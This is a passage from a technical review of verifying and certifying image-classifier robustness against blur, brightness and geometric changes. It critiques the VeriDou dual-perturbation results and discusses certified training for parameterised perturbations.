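| Sharpening | 43 | 40 |

Sharpening did little harm, probably because it exaggerates edges, whereas blur removes them. Not every failure under the full 9 × 9 box blur shows a weakness in the network, since the kernel spans more than a quarter of the image's width and people would also struggle with the blurred images.

On MNIST, the networks handled vertical blur far better than diagonal blur. Many handwritten digits have upright strokes, which keep their shape when smeared lengthwise, and this may explain part of the difference. The diagonal blurs are also longer, because the diagonal of a square grid is about 1.4 times its side. On CIFAR-10, the results for the four directions differed by at most four images, too few to mean much in a sample of 50.

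Each proof covers one kernel at varying strengths, so a network that is provably safe against motion blur at 0 and 45 degrees may still fail at 30. The layer can take several parameters, but adding the 0-degree and 45-degree kernels together doesn't produce a 30-degree blur, because the sum smears the picture in both of those directions instead of in a single direction between them.

### Freeing every entry of the kernel

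In *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues present VeriDou, a tool that lets every entry of a convolution kernel vary separately within chosen bounds, so a 5 × 5 kernel has up to 25 parameters and a 9 × 9 kernel up to 81. They call this a universal perturbation, and they call it restricted when a single strength parameter controls the kernel. To cover motion blur at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees, they vary each entry that the blur streak crosses at any of those angles.

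VeriDou can also add an independent change to each pixel after the blur, a combination called a dual perturbation. This order is physically realistic, because motion smears the light before the sensor adds its noise. It also simplifies verification, because blurring the noise would mean multiplying the unknown noise by the unknown kernel entries, which a linear layer can't do.

They ran 14,340 verification problems on five networks of 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. They counted a failure only if the altered picture stayed close to the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look.

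| Type of change | Share of problems with a counterexample |
|---|---|
| Independent pixel changes | 0% to 20%, depending on the network |
| Restricted kernels | Up to 53% (TinyImageNet) |
| Universal kernels | 89% on TinyImageNet |
| Dual | 65% to 99%, depending on the network |

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks which look robust to specific changes fail to generalise to broader ones, and that current assessments miss this.

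The rise from 53% to 99% in the table would be evidence about generalisation only if the sets were equally severe in some agreed sense. Every dual perturbation set contains the universal set with the same kernel bounds, because the pixel changes can all be zero. A larger set cannot have fewer counterexamples, just as raising ε cannot improve a network's robust accuracy. The limit on LPIPS makes the sets somewhat more comparable. Duong and colleagues also show heavily altered pictures from restricted sets that they had proved safe, next to dual counterexamples that look much closer to the originals. So the larger set contains failures that a user would care about, but the percentages don't measure how common they are in practice.

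The universal kernels can also change an image's brightness or contrast. VeriDou adds its free values to the identity kernel and does not require the resulting entries to sum to 1. In the paper's example for angles from 0 to 45 degrees, 11 entries of a 5 × 5 kernel can each vary between 0 and 1/5. The entries can then sum to anything from 1 to 3.2, so a plain grey area with a value of 0.3 can rise to 0.96. Some of the counterexamples may therefore result from changes in brightness or contrast rather than from blur.

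With those bounds, the set doesn't contain the blur it should cover. A full five-pixel motion blur has 1/5 in the centre, and getting there from the identity's 1 requires adding −4/5, which is outside the range from 0 to 1/5. In their proof that universal kernels include all restricted ones, Duong and colleagues construct the necessary values but don't check that they lie within the bounds. The matrix printed in the example omits the identity. Under that reading, the set includes the full blur, but it also includes a completely black picture and excludes the unaltered one. The experiments may have used more suitable bounds.

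Changing the definition to subtract each free value from the central entry would keep the brightness fixed, because the kernel would always sum to 1. The layer would still be linear.

The results for independent changes are also puzzling. The verifiers found no failures on CIFAR-100 with changes of up to 0.04, which is about 10 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Yet changes of 8 levels cause the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench to misclassify 18% of its pictures, and CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset. Perhaps the pixel values were on a different scale, or the verifiers ran out of time before finding failures. Either would make the jump from independent to dual perturbations look bigger than it is.

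### Training with parameters in place of pixels

Training networks to resist such changes takes bounds at every step, and these have to be both fast and reasonably tight.

Henriksen and Lomuscio found in 2023 that the standard training method needed changes to work well against bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness common in medical scans. A few coefficients describe the whole field, and the altered picture depends on them linearly. When they used interval bound propagation (IBP), the bounds were often very loose. Training with symbolic intervals, which keep track of how each value depends on the coefficients, raised certified robustness by up to 31% and also improved accuracy.

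This is the reverse of the usual result for ℓ∞ balls, where training with the loosest bounds worked best. The two-unit network suggests why. Pixels in an ℓ∞ ball vary independently, so intervals represent the input set exactly. With a bias field or a change of brightness, intervals discard the shared parameter at the input, so the network is trained against a far larger set than intended. Multiplying the extra layer into the network's first layer prevents this loss of information at the input, but intervals in later layers still don't capture every unit's dependence on the same few parameters.

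Verifiers for geometric changes, such as DeepG, take too long on each image to run inside a training loop. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built one that was fast enough and used it to train networks against changes such as rotation, scaling and shearing. On several datasets, they report the best deterministic guarantees for such changes and the best clean accuracy at the time. They were also the first to verify geometric robustness for a network used in autonomous driving.

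Training for blur came later. *Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) is motivated by camera shake, which causes motion blur that can make vision models fail in critical applications. Blur should be easier to train for than rotation, because the extra layer is exactly linear in the blur strength z and needs no correction for interpolation. Building the layer requires only two convolutions per image, which take very little time compared with running the network.

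The losses from earlier certified training also apply with hardly any change. In the IBP loss, the bound on the margin must hold for every strength z in a range instead of every picture in a ball. For losses such as MTL-IBP, which mix an attack with a bound, the attack becomes almost trivial, because a program can try 11 strengths from 0 to 1 and keep the worst instead of searching 3,072 dimensions with PGD. This search could miss a narrow band of failures between two strengths, but gradient masking doesn't affect it.

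The range of z still has to be short for intervals to be useful. For the three-pixel blur, cutting the range into ten parts reduces the change at a sharp edge from 85 grey levels to 8.5 per part, or about 4 in either direction. Interval training already handles changes well above that size. The program could train on one randomly chosen part at each step, so the cuts needn't make a step slower. The verifier would check all ten parts afterwards.

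Choosing the right set of changes is harder. An ℓ∞ ball needs only a radius, and the same definition works for every picture and every camera. For blur, someone has to choose the kernels, and a certificate covers only those. A hand-held camera rarely moves in a perfectly straight line while the shutter is open, and the curved blur it produces is outside the families of straight blurs that Brückner and Lomuscio tested.
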